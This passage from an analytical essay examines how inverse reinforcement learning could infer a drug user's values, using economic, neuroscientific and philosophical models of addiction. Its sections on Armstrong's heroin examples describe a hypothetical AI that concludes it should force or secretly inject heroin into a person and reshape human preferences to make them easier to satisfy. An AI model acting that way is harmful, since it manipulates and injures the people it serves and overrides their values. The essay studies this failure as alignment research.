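His self-knowledge makes him worse off. If later losses count at full weight, he loses 3 by starting on day 1, while the naive man loses 2 by starting on day 4. He lacks a way to bind himself. If he could make the drug permanently unavailable on day 1, he would get 0 instead of −0.5, so he would pay up to 0.5 to do it. The naive man would pay nothing, since he expects to abstain anyway. Willingness to pay for fewer options is therefore a sign of this kind of bias that economists can look for in experiments.

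The same reasoning gives the day on which each man would start for any value of L, with b = 0.5 for the two biased men and the party known in advance:

| Later loss L | Rational | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Day 4 | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 3 to 4 | Never | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| 4 to 6 | Never | Day 4 | Day 1 |
| Above 6 | Never | Never | Never |

An observer who sees a man start on day 4 and assumes he is rational will conclude that L is below 3. If the man is naive, L is actually between 4 and 6, so the observer has ruled out the true value. But an observer who knows the man is naive can learn more about L from him than from a rational man, because a naive man does one of three things depending on L and a rational man does one of only two.

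### Can a bias be useful to the observer?

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found both effects in simulations. They took the equation that a rational planner solves and altered one part at a time to produce agents that were short-sighted, overoptimistic, loss-averse and so on. They measured how well an observer could recover each agent's reward function. In 20 random environments with 10 states each, every kind of irrationality except loss aversion had some setting at which a correctly informed observer learned more than it could from a fully rational agent.

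Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans well ahead merges the same way whether he likes high speeds or low ones. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake on the wrong side, which reveals his preference. The test had four possible sets of preferences, so an observer could learn at most ln 4, or about 1.39 units of information. The observer gained 0.70 units from drivers who looked three steps ahead, but only 0.004 from drivers who looked seven steps ahead.

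An observer who misjudged the bias by assuming noisy rationality could end up with worse estimates than one who ignored the behaviour and kept to the prior. In many cases, getting the type of bias right was enough, even if the observer had its strength wrong. This is encouraging, because nobody is likely to know a drug-taker's b exactly. But Chan and colleagues simulated all their people and told the observer which bias each one had. Having a system learn the biases from data is harder, and they note that when Shah and colleagues tried it, the benefit was very limited.

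More recently, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied real people in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They fitted a model in which a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others, and tested it on 52 people who steered a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who drove a simulated car on a highway. On episodes held back from training, the model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7 per cent of the time in the first task and 71.8 per cent in the second, compared with 54.9 and 62.9 per cent for standard IRL with unlimited foresight.

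This is good evidence that limited foresight helps to predict behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model infers people's values correctly, because nobody knows the true reward functions of the 99 participants. Kim and colleagues report that the reward their model learned was consistent with the reward learned by the standard method, so the improvement seems to have come from the planner. Steinhardt and Evans give an example of a model that predicts behaviour well but is wrong about values. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, and a model in which he simply enjoys boring tasks is right 99 per cent of the time.

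Treating b as a fixed number is also a problem. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured people's discounting repeatedly and found that it varied systematically within the same person. If the man's L is 5, a drop in b from 0.5 to 0.35 would make him start on an ordinary day, with no party. An observer who assumed a constant b would look for something special about that day to explain his choice.

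### Other accounts of the mistake

*What Are Biases, Anyway? Multiple Type Signatures*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes that what people call biases can be formally very different kinds of object. The biases in theories of addiction differ in this way. Present bias changes how much later losses count, while a false belief changes how likely they seem. Economists and computer scientists have also proposed that the drug wears down self-control, that it sometimes bypasses deliberation, and that a person has two systems with different goals.

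**Temptation.** In Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), *Harmful Addiction*, a person's welfare depends on what he could have chosen as well as on what he chose. If he consumed an amount d₀ of the drug last period, the value of his situation now is

W(d₀) = max [u(c, d) + σ(d₀) v(d) + δ W(d)] − max [σ(d₀) v(d̂)]

Here c is ordinary consumption, d is the amount of the drug he takes now, and d̂ is the most tempting amount on offer. The term u + δW is the commitment utility, which represents how he would rank the options if he could bind himself in advance. The term σv is the temptation. A drug is addictive if past use increases σ, which gives temptation more weight.

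Suppose a person's commitment utility is −2 for using a drug and 0 for abstaining, and the temptation to use is 1. Using gives him −2 + 1 − 1 = −2. Abstaining gives him 0 − 1 = −1, where the 1 is the disutility of self-control, so he abstains. After a period of use, the temptation has risen to 3. Using still gives −2, but abstaining now gives −3, so he uses, even though his commitment utility still ranks abstaining above using.

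In the ten-day record, if the temptation is T on each of the first four days, he starts when the pleasure plus T exceeds L, so L lies between 2 + T and 3 + T. The record now constrains the difference L − T, whereas under present bias it constrained a product, and an observer who does not know T is no better able to infer L.

Gul and Pesendorfer assume that people make the best choice available under the circumstances, so they would not call the dose a mistake in the full sense. For the man with a temptation of 3, using is better than resisting, but he would be better off if the drug were out of reach. In their model, prohibition can therefore make users better off, while a tax makes them worse off because it leaves the temptation in place and raises the price of giving in. The model also predicts cycles in which a user takes more and more, goes on a binge, checks into a clinic and starts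 again.

Present bias with sophisticated users gives the opposite prediction about taxes. Gruber and Kőszegi's estimate implies that smokers should vote for a cigarette tax of at least a dollar a pack. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a 2002 Connecticut poll in which 66 per cent of smokers opposed a 61-cent tax increase and 32 per cent supported it. The poll does not settle much, because some supporters may have been thinking of the state's budget deficit, and a naive smoker who expects to quit soon would see no use for the tax either.

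**Cues.** The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue in *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* that drug users make real mistakes. In their model the brain has a cold mode, in which a person considers all his options and foresees their consequences, and a hot mode, in which he thinks about little but the high. Cues in the environment, such as a place where he used to take the drug, can set off the hot mode, and then he always takes it. His preferences are the same in both modes.

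If a drug user tries to abstain, he fails with a probability p that depends on his history of use. With p = 0.1 each day, he has a 73 per cent chance of abstaining for three days and only a 4 per cent chance of abstaining for thirty. This fits the fact that addicts often stop for a while, even through painful withdrawal, and then relapse. Bernheim and Rangel think present bias and temptation costs cannot explain this pattern.

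On this view, choices made in the hot mode are no evidence of what a person values, so an IRL observer should leave them out. But the observer would need to know which choices those were, and a list of actions does not include this. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) may help. It presents a way to estimate from someone's actions what they tend to notice and overlook, but applies it to artificial agents in driving scenes, a setting very different from craving.

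In their cue theory, Bernheim and Rangel assume that someone who has never used the drug cannot enter the hot mode, since p is zero before the first dose. The man was therefore not in the hot mode when he took his first dose, and he knew that it might lead to later mistakes and that he could never return to his original state. On this theory, L was between 2 and 3, starting was worth it, and any mistakes came on days 5 to 10 of the record.

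*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models a person as having two reward functions, one for a fast, automatic system 1 and one for a slow, deliberate system 2. System 2 makes the final choice, but overruling system 1 carries a penalty of ψ times the reward system 1 gives up.

In his example, system 1 values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. Eating the donut now is worth −1 overall, and choosing the kale is worth 1 − ψ, so the person picks the kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, system 1 discounts it more than system 2 does, with a discount factor of 0.6 compared with 0.99, and the limit rises to 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ = 3 will eat a donut today and order kale for tomorrow.

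Peysakhovich then simulated such agents on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie, and applied several IRL models to 50 of their walks. A model that assumed rationality inferred that the agents liked donuts, because they ate one whenever they started close to it. It did so even though he had given it their true discount rates. Models with the right two-system structure inferred that only system 1 liked donuts. Other models had a slightly wrong structure, with a false assumption about whether system 1 foresees what system 2 will do later. Their results were mixed, and an error in one direction was enough to produce the wrong answer about donuts.

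Even the successful models recover two reward functions, and someone has to decide which one is the person's. Peysakhovich assumes it is that of system 2, the deliberate system. This assumption is normative, because behaviour alone does not show what counts as a mistake or a true preference. Most people would probably agree with him about donuts, but it is less obvious that the deliberate system is always right, since people can also deliberate their way into overwork or needless self-denial.

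### What a bias leaves unexplained

Present bias explains the first dose well, but it explains days 5 to 10 much less well. On day 3 the man refused a pleasure of 2, and if his values and his b are the same on day 5, we need another reason why he now takes the drug on an ordinary day. Perhaps each dose relieves withdrawal, or perhaps most of the damage is already done and one more dose would do little more harm. Both reasons are about what dependence has done to him and would apply to a man with no present bias.

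The standard model of present bias leaves out such effects. According to *Present bias*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, the quasi-hyperbolic model keeps ordinary discounting's assumptions that the utility function is the same in every period and that consumption in one period does not affect the utility of consumption in another. Economists modelling addiction have to add dependence on past consumption separately, as Gruber and Kőszegi did.

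Suppose that on day 10 someone offers the man a free, painless cure that starts next week and would spare him a further loss of M, measured by his original values. Present bias gives him no reason to refuse, because everything at stake lies in the future and he values the cure at bM, which is positive however small b is. If the cure began today with withdrawal pain of size c, he might well refuse it, because bM could be less than c. The other accounts of the mistake also predict that he would accept the painless cure. It would reduce the temptation he faces, a man in the cold mode would see its benefits, and events next week have little effect on system 1.

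Some users might still refuse the cure, like Bob, the smoker Steinhardt and Evans imagine. If they refuse because they are in denial or expect to relapse, they hold a false belief, and we could test that explanation by correcting the belief. If the man in the ten-day record understood what the cure would do, believed it would last, and still did not want it next week or at any later date, no bias described here would explain his refusal.

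## The view that the drug overwrites the original values

If the drug overwrote the man's original values, his behaviour no longer depends on them. He would take the drug every day and refuse the painless cure whatever those values were, so his refusal is no evidence that he originally valued the drug. An observer who wants to know what he valued on day 3 should therefore disregard everything he did after his first dose.

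A man with present bias still acts on his values, though badly. If the later loss had been large enough, he would have refused the dose at the party. Once a drug has overwritten someone's values, how much he loses by those values no longer affects what he does.

### An AI that learns the facts and behaves worse

In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave him alone. The person can then strongly seek heroin, seek it, be indifferent to it, avoid it or strongly avoid it. These responses matter only as evidence of what he prefers. He will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on him, and moderately avoid it otherwise.

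The AI does not know this at first. It considers five simple utility functions, ranging from a strong liking for heroin to a strong dislike. A strong liking gives forcing a value of 2 and not forcing −2, while a mild dislike gives them −1 and 1. The AI also considers compound functions, which are conditional rewards. In one, the person strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on him and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. There are 25 combinations, but five repeat the simple functions, leaving 20 new ones. The AI assumes that the person is rational, meaning that he always acts in line with his utility function.

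The AI starts with a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 0.45 to strong dislike, 0.45 to mild dislike, and 0.1 to everything else. Even if the whole of that last tenth went to strong liking, the expected utilities would be

Forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Not forcing: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

so the AI leaves the person alone.

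Suppose the AI learns exactly how he would respond in each case before it acts. The only candidate that makes both responses rational is the compound function with a strong preference for heroin after forcing and a mild preference against it otherwise. That function assigns a value of 2 to forcing and 1 to not forcing, so the AI forces heroin on him.

The AI behaved well when it could barely predict the person, but it now predicts him perfectly and behaves badly. Further observation would not help, because a sufficiently complicated utility function can make any behaviour look rational. The AI also does not classify its actions as manipulation, because it treats the person's utility function as a historical fact that it cannot influence. A designer might have expected this assumption to prevent manipulation.

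Armstrong's diagnosis is that the AI has the wrong planner. With the right one, a person who has had heroin forced on him strongly seeks more of it whatever his utility function is. Every candidate then gives that response a probability of 1, so it cannot favour one candidate over another. The AI can still learn from what he does when left alone. His mild avoidance rules out strong dislike and leaves mild dislike, with its 0.45, and some compound functions that share at most 0.1. On these figures, not forcing is worth 1, and forcing is worth at most

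(0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2) / 0.55, or about −0.45

With the same prior and the same facts, the AI now leaves him alone.

### The constant that behaviour cannot reveal

The AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor objected that the disaster does not follow from the model. If the compound function that the AI ends up with gave everything that happens after forcing a value 1,000 lower, the person would behave the same way. He never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on him, and once it has, all his options are worth 1,000 less. But forcing would then be worth −998, while not forcing would still be worth 1. The AI could learn either function, depending on its prior, so the model does not determine what it will do.

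Armstrong replied that utility functions always need to be put on a common scale before they are compared, and that the same procedure might also work for the two branches of a compound function. He had first thought of the problem in terms of reward signals, where the AI estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person works for it. Desperate seeking would then be evidence that life with heroin has a high value. Taylor asked why it was not evidence that life without heroin now has a very low value. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. A drug that only relieved its own withdrawal symptoms would also make people seek it desperately, and forcing it on someone would only harm them.

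Taylor seems to be right about this. The 2 and the 1 come from a scoring rule that converts how strongly a person seeks something into an amount of utility, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports that rule. So Armstrong has not shown that such an AI would force heroin on people.

Taylor's objection strengthens his argument that the AI can't solve the problem by learning, because it adds another quantity that the AI cannot observe. She suggested looking at whether the person tries to bring about the event that separates the two branches. If he never tries to influence it either way, the AI should treat the branches as equally good. It would then have no incentive either to force heroin on someone who has no say in the matter or to refrain from doing so. This is safer than an AI that has an incentive to force the drug on him, but not much safer if a small convenience could lead it to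 do the same.

They also disagreed about what to call the behaviour. Armstrong described it as manipulating people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for example by replacing someone's hard-to-satisfy preferences about art and meaning with a single desire for heroin. Taylor answered that an addict might want twice as much heroin as the AI could supply, in which case his preferences would have become harder to satisfy. The choice of description affects predictions, because an AI optimising for easily satisfied preferences would not create an addict it couldn't supply.

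### Feast or heroin

A year later, Armstrong gave a second example, in which he varied the planner and the reward function separately. An AI can choose whether to secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin if injected and a massive feast if not.

The three candidate reward functions are pleasure, enjoyment and a twisted reward. Pleasure assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast. Enjoyment, which Armstrong defines as pleasure that common judgement endorses as genuine, assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to the feast. The twisted reward equals pleasure after an injection and enjoyment otherwise.

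There are also two planners. The rational planner always picks the option with the higher reward. The forced planner is rational without an injection but always picks heroin after one. (Armstrong's text has the forced planner being rational after an injection, but this must be a slip, because it contradicts the rest of the example.)

Three pairs of planner and reward fit the person's behavior: the rational planner with the twisted reward, and the forced planner with either the twisted reward or enjoyment. The rational planner with enjoyment does not fit, because it would choose the feast even after an injection. Pleasure does not fit with either planner, because a person who wanted only pleasure would choose heroin even without an injection.

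Armstrong then proposes two measures of whether the AI's action has overridden the person's values. One is regret, the gap between the reward the person could have got after the AI's action and the reward he actually gets:

Regret = V*(R | A) − V(R | A)

Here A is the AI's action, V* is the expected reward if the person then acts optimally under R, and V is the expected reward from what he actually does. The other measure, used above to define overwriting, is whether his behaviour after A still depends on R at all.

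| Planner and reward | Regret after injection | Does behaviour after injection depend on the reward? | Better action for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, twisted | 1 − 1 = 0 | Yes | Inject (1 against 1/2) |
| Forced, twisted | 1 − 1 = 0 | No | Inject (1 against 1/2) |
| Forced, enjoyment | 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 | No | Do not inject (1/2 against 0) |

Without an injection, regret is zero for all three pairs. Armstrong gives a maximum regret of 1/2 in every case, but by his own definition this is wrong for both pairs with the twisted reward. His figure appears to be the difference between the AI's two options, which is 1/2 each time.

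Taylor's objection applies to the last column of the table. If we subtract 1 from the twisted reward for everything that happens after an injection, injecting is worth 0 and the AI's better action changes. Regret does not have this problem because it compares two outcomes that follow the same action, so any constant cancels out.

But regret is a poor measure of overwriting. With the forced planner and the twisted reward, regret is zero because the man's reward function happens to favour heroin, even though the injection completely controls his behaviour. Regret can also be high when nothing has been overwritten. The naive man with present bias and a later loss of 5 has a regret of 2 when he starts at the party, yet he would have abstained if the loss had been 7, so his values still affect what he does. Armstrong is aware of this problem. An AI that aims for zero regret has to correct every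 human inefficiency, and he sees no clear line between not forcing people to act against their rewards and making sure they maximise them.

Dependence on the reward gives the right answer in both cases, but it is harder to apply because it requires knowing what the person would do if he had different values, which nobody can observe directly.

An observer can use either measure to detect overwriting only after choosing a planner and a reward function. Armstrong points out that someone could also model people as opioid maximisers who lose their rationality when they don't get an injection. On that model the reward is pleasure throughout, the person who chooses the feast has a regret of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and the AI harms him by withholding heroin. The model fits his behaviour perfectly, but most people would reject it because of what they already believe about heroin and feasts.

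### When the person takes the drug himself

In both of Armstrong's examples, someone else administers the drug, so the person makes no choice before his values stop controlling his behavior. The man in the ten-day record made four such choices, and the drug cannot have overwritten his values before he took it.

Suppose that after the first dose he takes the drug every day, whatever his original values were. Each of days 5 to 10 then contributes a factor of 1 to the probability of the record under every reward function, so these days provide no evidence about his original values.

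Excluding the later days reverses the result. In the simple model with no look-ahead, the full record made a liking of 0.85 about 30 times as probable as an equally strong dislike, but the first four days alone make the dislike about 5.4 times as probable as the liking. Carrying on for a year no longer raises the estimate, because the extra days are excluded too.

Overwriting does not explain the man's choice on day 4. An observer who is certain that the drug overwrote his values still has to decide whether he chose rationally, which puts the later loss L between 2 and 3, or had present bias, which puts L higher.

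Taylor's objection is weaker when the man takes the drug himself, because his choices provide evidence that an injection by an AI without warning would not. The constant that the AI could not observe is the value of being in the dependent branch at all, which is L in the ten-day record. The man controlled whether he entered that branch, and on three days he chose not to. Given an assumption about how well he was planning, those refusals put a lower limit on L.

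Discarding days 5 to 10 is only safe if the overwriting is complete. Suppose an observer believes that the drug controls the man on 90 per cent of days and that his original values decide on the rest. If he liked the drug by 0.85, he would take it on 97 per cent of days, and if he disliked it by the same amount, on 93 per cent. Taking it six days in a row then favours liking over disliking by a factor of only 1.3. But a year of daily use favours liking by a factor of about 4 million, which overwhelms the evidence from the first four days. If the drug actually controls him completely, the observer's small error about the planner leads to the conclusion that he liked the drug all along.

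A model that assumes complete overwriting can mistake an ordinary new habit for a change of values. A man who tried swimming on day 4 and then swam every day would produce the same record as the drug user, and a model on which the first swim overwrote his values would give days 5 to 10 a probability of 1. A model on which he likes swimming and chooses noisily could not fit those days better. Someone discussing the heroin model suggested another harmless case with the same formal structure, in which a person receives a single sock and then looks for another. So an observer needs some reason from outside the record to think that drugs overwrite values and that swimming or receiving a sock does not.

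### A learning signal that never reaches zero

A drug might overwrite the taker's original values by interfering with how the brain learns what is worth doing. Redish (2004) modeled this in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* using temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that many neuroscientists also use to describe the brain.

The learner keeps an estimate V of how much future reward each situation leads to. When it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

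δ = γᵈ [R(next) + V(next)] − V(now)

R is the reward on arrival, and γᵈ discounts for the delay d. The learner then adds a fraction η of the error δ to V(now). If the outcome is better than expected, δ is positive and the estimate goes up. Once the estimate is correct, δ is zero and learning stops. Experiments suggest that brief bursts of dopamine carry this error signal. Dopamine neurons respond to a surprising reward, but once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead.

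Cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish therefore adds a surge D that learning cannot cancel:

δ = max { γᵈ [R(next) + V(next)] − V(now) + D, D }

The error can never fall below D, so every dose raises the estimate, without limit.

In his simulations the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of only 0.025. If η is 0.1, and we ignore discounting and anything that comes after the dose, the estimate passes its correct value of 1 after about 36 doses. Each dose then adds 0.0025, so after another 400 doses the estimate is 2. The learner picks options in proportion to their estimated values, so the odds of it choosing the drug over a natural reward of 1 have gone from even to 2 to 1, although the drug is no more rewarding than it was at the start.

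Standard IRL assumes that choices follow from correct estimates of value, so it would represent this damage to the planner as a stronger liking for the drug. After 436 doses, it would estimate the man's liking at twice its actual strength.

The change in Redish's model is more gradual than Armstrong's overwriting. His simulated addicts still chose the drug less often when the alternative was larger, and he cites experiments in which people and animals did the same with cocaine when offered money or food. He predicts that this sensitivity declines with use. He also presents the model as a rival to Becker and Murphy's, since his addict eventually turns down larger rewards for smaller ones. He predicts that addicts become less sensitive to price, whereas he takes their model to predict that demand for drugs responds to price much as demand for natural rewards does.

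Redish thought the brain probably compensates, and did not believe that the estimates grow for ever. When he made dopamine 1 per cent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the behaviour was similar.

### Testing the model in rats

Two later findings support the model's assumptions. Keiflin and Janak (2015), in *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction*, review an experiment on blocking, which is the failure to learn about a new cue when an old one already predicts the reward. Rats learned that a sound meant sugar, and experimenters then added a light to the sound. Rats ordinarily learn little about the light, because the sugar no longer surprises them. But they did learn about it when the experimenters used a laser to activate their dopamine neurons just as the sugar arrived. Activating the neurons at other times had no such effect, so the dopamine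 burst seems to act as an error signal. Keiflin and Janak also report that the dopamine response to cocaine persists after rats have learned to expect the drug, while the response to food fades.

If a drug always produces a positive error, as Redish assumed, it should never show blocking. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested this in rats and found that cocaine did show blocking.

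Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argue that cocaine was the wrong drug to test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and, they say, inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, so it may not imitate the error signal. This defence is not very convincing, because Redish built his model on assumptions about cocaine, and Keiflin and Janak cite evidence that cocaine increases burst firing in awake rats.

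Jaffe and colleagues used nicotine instead, with food for comparison, in 134 rats. Rats in the blocking groups spent ten days learning that one cue predicted the reward, and then a second cue was added for four days. In the other groups the first cue did not predict the reward, so it should not have blocked learning about the second. All the rats could then press a lever that turned on the second cue or a lever that did nothing. A rat that had learned nothing about the second cue would press the two levers about equally often.

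| Reward | Share of presses for the second cue, no blocking expected | Share of presses, blocking expected |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Blocking, in which earlier learning about one cue reduces learning about a second, occurred with food but not with nicotine. But neither nicotine group pressed for the second cue significantly more than chance, so there was hardly any learning for the first cue to block.

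The positive result came from the rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. Among those in the blocking groups, seven nicotine rats made 74 per cent of their presses for the second cue, and eight food rats made 66 per cent. The drop from the first cue to the second was statistically significant for food but not for nicotine. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish describes this as exactly what his model predicted and suggests that only a minority of animals come to overvalue drugs. That may be true, but a difference of 8 percentage points between groups of seven and eight rats is weak evidence for it.

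The same chapter reports another failure of Redish's model. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. Experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. Under the model, the remaining lever should have gained value with every dose, however small, but the results did not fit this prediction.

Another problem with the formula is that δ can never be less than D, so a punishment that came with the drug could not lower the estimate even on the first dose. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (2013) points out that animals ignore such harm only after prolonged use. Its own model, which also allows drugs to show blocking, has several levels of decision, from abstract plans down to detailed habits. Early on, punishment gives drug-seeking a negative value at the abstract level and the animal stops.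 After long use, the lower levels have a strong preference for the drug that the abstract level no longer corrects. On this account, the man's original values would still have had some influence on day 5, and an observer who discarded everything after the first dose would lose some usable evidence.

### Wanting and liking

Redish's error signal does not measure pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that how strongly an animal seeks a reward and how much it enjoys the reward can vary separately. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* describes how they altered dopamine and opioid signals in rats and watched the animals' faces for expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changes in dopamine affected how strongly the rats sought a reward but not how much pleasure their faces showed. Changes in opioid signals did affect their expressions. Similarly, when people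 in earlier studies could stimulate sites in their own brains, the sites they stimulated most were not always the ones they found most pleasant.

Berridge and Robinson call the pull "wanting" (technically, incentive salience) and the pleasure "liking". Zhang, Berridge and colleagues describe incentive salience as a magnet-like quality that a cue takes on (*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, 2009). Incentive salience depends both on what the animal has learned and on the state of its brain when it meets the cue again. Redish considers his estimate V closer to wanting than to liking.

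IRL infers values from what people seek, so on this account it measures wanting. A user who seeks cocaine more and more but enjoys it no more than before would appear to value it increasingly. If wanting can grow without liking, there is reason to treat drug-taking as weaker evidence of values than most other behaviour, even if the drug has not taken complete control.

Neuroscience can separate wanting from liking, but someone still has to make the normative assumption that one of them, or neither, is the person's true reward. The separation alone doesn't show that the person values what they like. Heroin acts on the opioid system, so it may well increase both, and in Armstrong's feast example heroin is the more pleasurable option. Armstrong had to introduce enjoyment, which appeals to common judgement, to conclude that the feast is better.

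### Which days to discard

Drugs may also damage a person's ability to work out consequences. *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight* (2024) reports that rats that had given themselves cocaine did worse on a task that requires combining separately learned associations, even four weeks after their last access to the drug. Rats that received an experimental drug before each session did not have this deficit. A user with this kind of damage might still have his original values but be unable to see which actions serve them. The treatment result also suggests that the damage can sometimes be reversed, though we would need evidence from drug users to know how often people recover.

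Psychologists have a test for something close to Armstrong's question of whether behaviour still depends on the reward. They train a rat to press a lever for cheese, then make the cheese repulsive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. The rat will stop pressing if it was doing so to get the cheese, but carry on if it was pressing out of habit. According to *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, several studies suggest that cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol push animals towards habit. This is the most direct evidence here for anything like overwriting. However, the chapter also notes that an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs is planning around what he expects to get, rather than following a well-practised habit.

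The chapter concludes that addiction is a symptom with many possible causes, and that finding the cause in a particular person requires specially designed tests, not just evidence of prolonged use. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) goes further and suggests that models based on faulty dopamine signals, which fit the view of addiction as a chronic brain disease, may misrepresent what addiction is like for the people who have it. If either is right, an observer should not discard days 5 to 10 merely because the man was taking a drug then.

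The painless cure could be one such test. In Redish's model, the man might refuse it because he has learned to overvalue anything that leads to the drug, and the cure leads away from it. If his trouble is "wanting", his answer should vary with his state and the cues around him, so he might refuse in the room where he usually takes the drug and accept in a doctor's office. If the drug has completely overwritten his values, he will refuse in both places. If he accepted even once after considering it, that would be a reason to think that some of his later choices still come from his original values.

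## The view that the person's own judgements about their preferences should decide

The man in the ten-day record may have opinions about his own preferences. Before his first dose he may have hoped never to want the drug every day, and by day 8 he may be content to want it. On this view, these meta-preferences determine which of his choices express his values, so a machine should help him act on the desires he endorses and treat those he rejects as obstacles.

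### Three addicts who take the same drug

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, gave the classic philosophical account of such preferences. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what craving is like. The doctor wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and might even make sure he can't get any. Usually, though, someone who wants to have a desire also wants it to move him to act. Frankfurt calls this further want a second-order volition, and he thinks having such volitions is essential to being a person.

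He then describes three addicts. They have the same physiological addiction, and none of them can resist it.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving faded he would try to revive it. The craving would move him whether he approved or not, so Frankfurt does not think his will is free. But Frankfurt does think the addict takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own.

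The wanton may also want both to take the drug and to refrain, but he does not care which desire he acts on. He may reason carefully about how to get the drug without ever asking whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it.

The unwilling addict, the willing addict and the wanton would all take the drug every day on days 5 to 10, so an IRL system would infer that they like it equally. If offered the painless cure, the unwilling addict would accept it and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton would follow whichever inclination was stronger at the time and might also refuse, so a refusal is not enough to show that someone is a willing addict.

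Frankfurt was writing about free will and did not discuss whose desires a machine should serve. His account seems to extend easily to helping the unwilling addict quit. Supplying the willing addict with drugs is more contentious, and the account offers no guidance about the wanton, who has no second-order volitions.

### Parfit's addictive drug

A machine could ignore meta-preferences and satisfy as many desires as possible, giving more weight to stronger ones. Parfit (1984) has a well-known objection to this in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose that someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections are pleasant or painful in themselves, but the desire becomes very painful if you do not satisfy it within an hour. You will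 always have plenty of the drug, and the rest of your life will go on as before.

Parfit calls theories that add up satisfied desires Summative. Suppose each morning's satisfied desire for the drug adds 10 to your total, and your frustrated wish not to be an addict subtracts 100. After eleven mornings your total is 110 − 100 = 10, and it rises by 10 a day from then on. On a Summative theory, the person who injected you has therefore made you better off. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree, because creating a desire and then satisfying it leaves you no better off, and you now have to keep the drug at hand.

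Parfit's case also strengthens Armstrong's worry that an AI might give people preferences that are easy to satisfy. Taylor's reply to that worry relied on the supply falling short, but in Parfit's case the drug never runs out.

An obvious way to repair the theory is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit replies that someone in great pain strongly desires to be out of that state, and would prefer not to have that desire, because without it the state would not be painful. The repaired theory would ignore the desire and so imply that great pain is not bad for that person.

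Frankfurt's second-order volitions offer a way around this. A theory that counted only the desires people want to act on would count the desire for relief of a man in pain, because he wants that desire to move him to act. But it would also count the desire for the morning injections, because once you are addicted and know that missing an injection will hurt, you want to act on that desire.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about your life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. In his example, you would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to stop. Your desire for the drug each morning does not count separately, because you already took it into account when you formed that preference. This gives a clear answer because your opinion is the same before and after the injection, but other drug-takers may change theirs.

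### Armstrong's proposal

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that an AI should model people's meta-preferences explicitly and try to follow them. He starts with a list of irrationalities that are hard to treat as true preferences plus noise:

- People procrastinate on tasks they would generally prefer to get on with.
- Most people who survive a suicide attempt never try again.
- People have prejudices that they do not want and may not notice.
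- Many people who prize rationality wish to be consistent and fail.
- The young do not want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old.
- People generally take on the preferences of their social group.
- Addicts may say they want to continue, and act accordingly, although they might have wanted never to start if they had not become addicted.
- What people say they want conflicts with what their behaviour reveals.
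- People want to have certain beliefs, such as religious ones, or at least not to lose them.

Armstrong complains that an AI watching ordinary behaviour has no principled way to resolve these conflicts, though he does not claim that they are impossible to resolve. If a person says one thing and does another, the AI could legitimately take either as the truth.

He therefore suggests a model with two parts:

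reward function = revealed preferences + bias term

The revealed preferences are what the person's behaviour suggests he wants. The bias term corrects these preferences. His higher-order preferences completely determine the bias term, so something counts as a bias only if he regards it as one at some level.

Two kinds of meta-preference go into the bias term. An unendorsed factor, such as prejudice or worry, influences a person's decisions although he does not want it to. A decision desideratum, such as consistency over time, is a property that he wants his decisions to have but that they lack. The two overlap, since time itself could also be an unendorsed factor for someone whose decisions are inconsistent over time.

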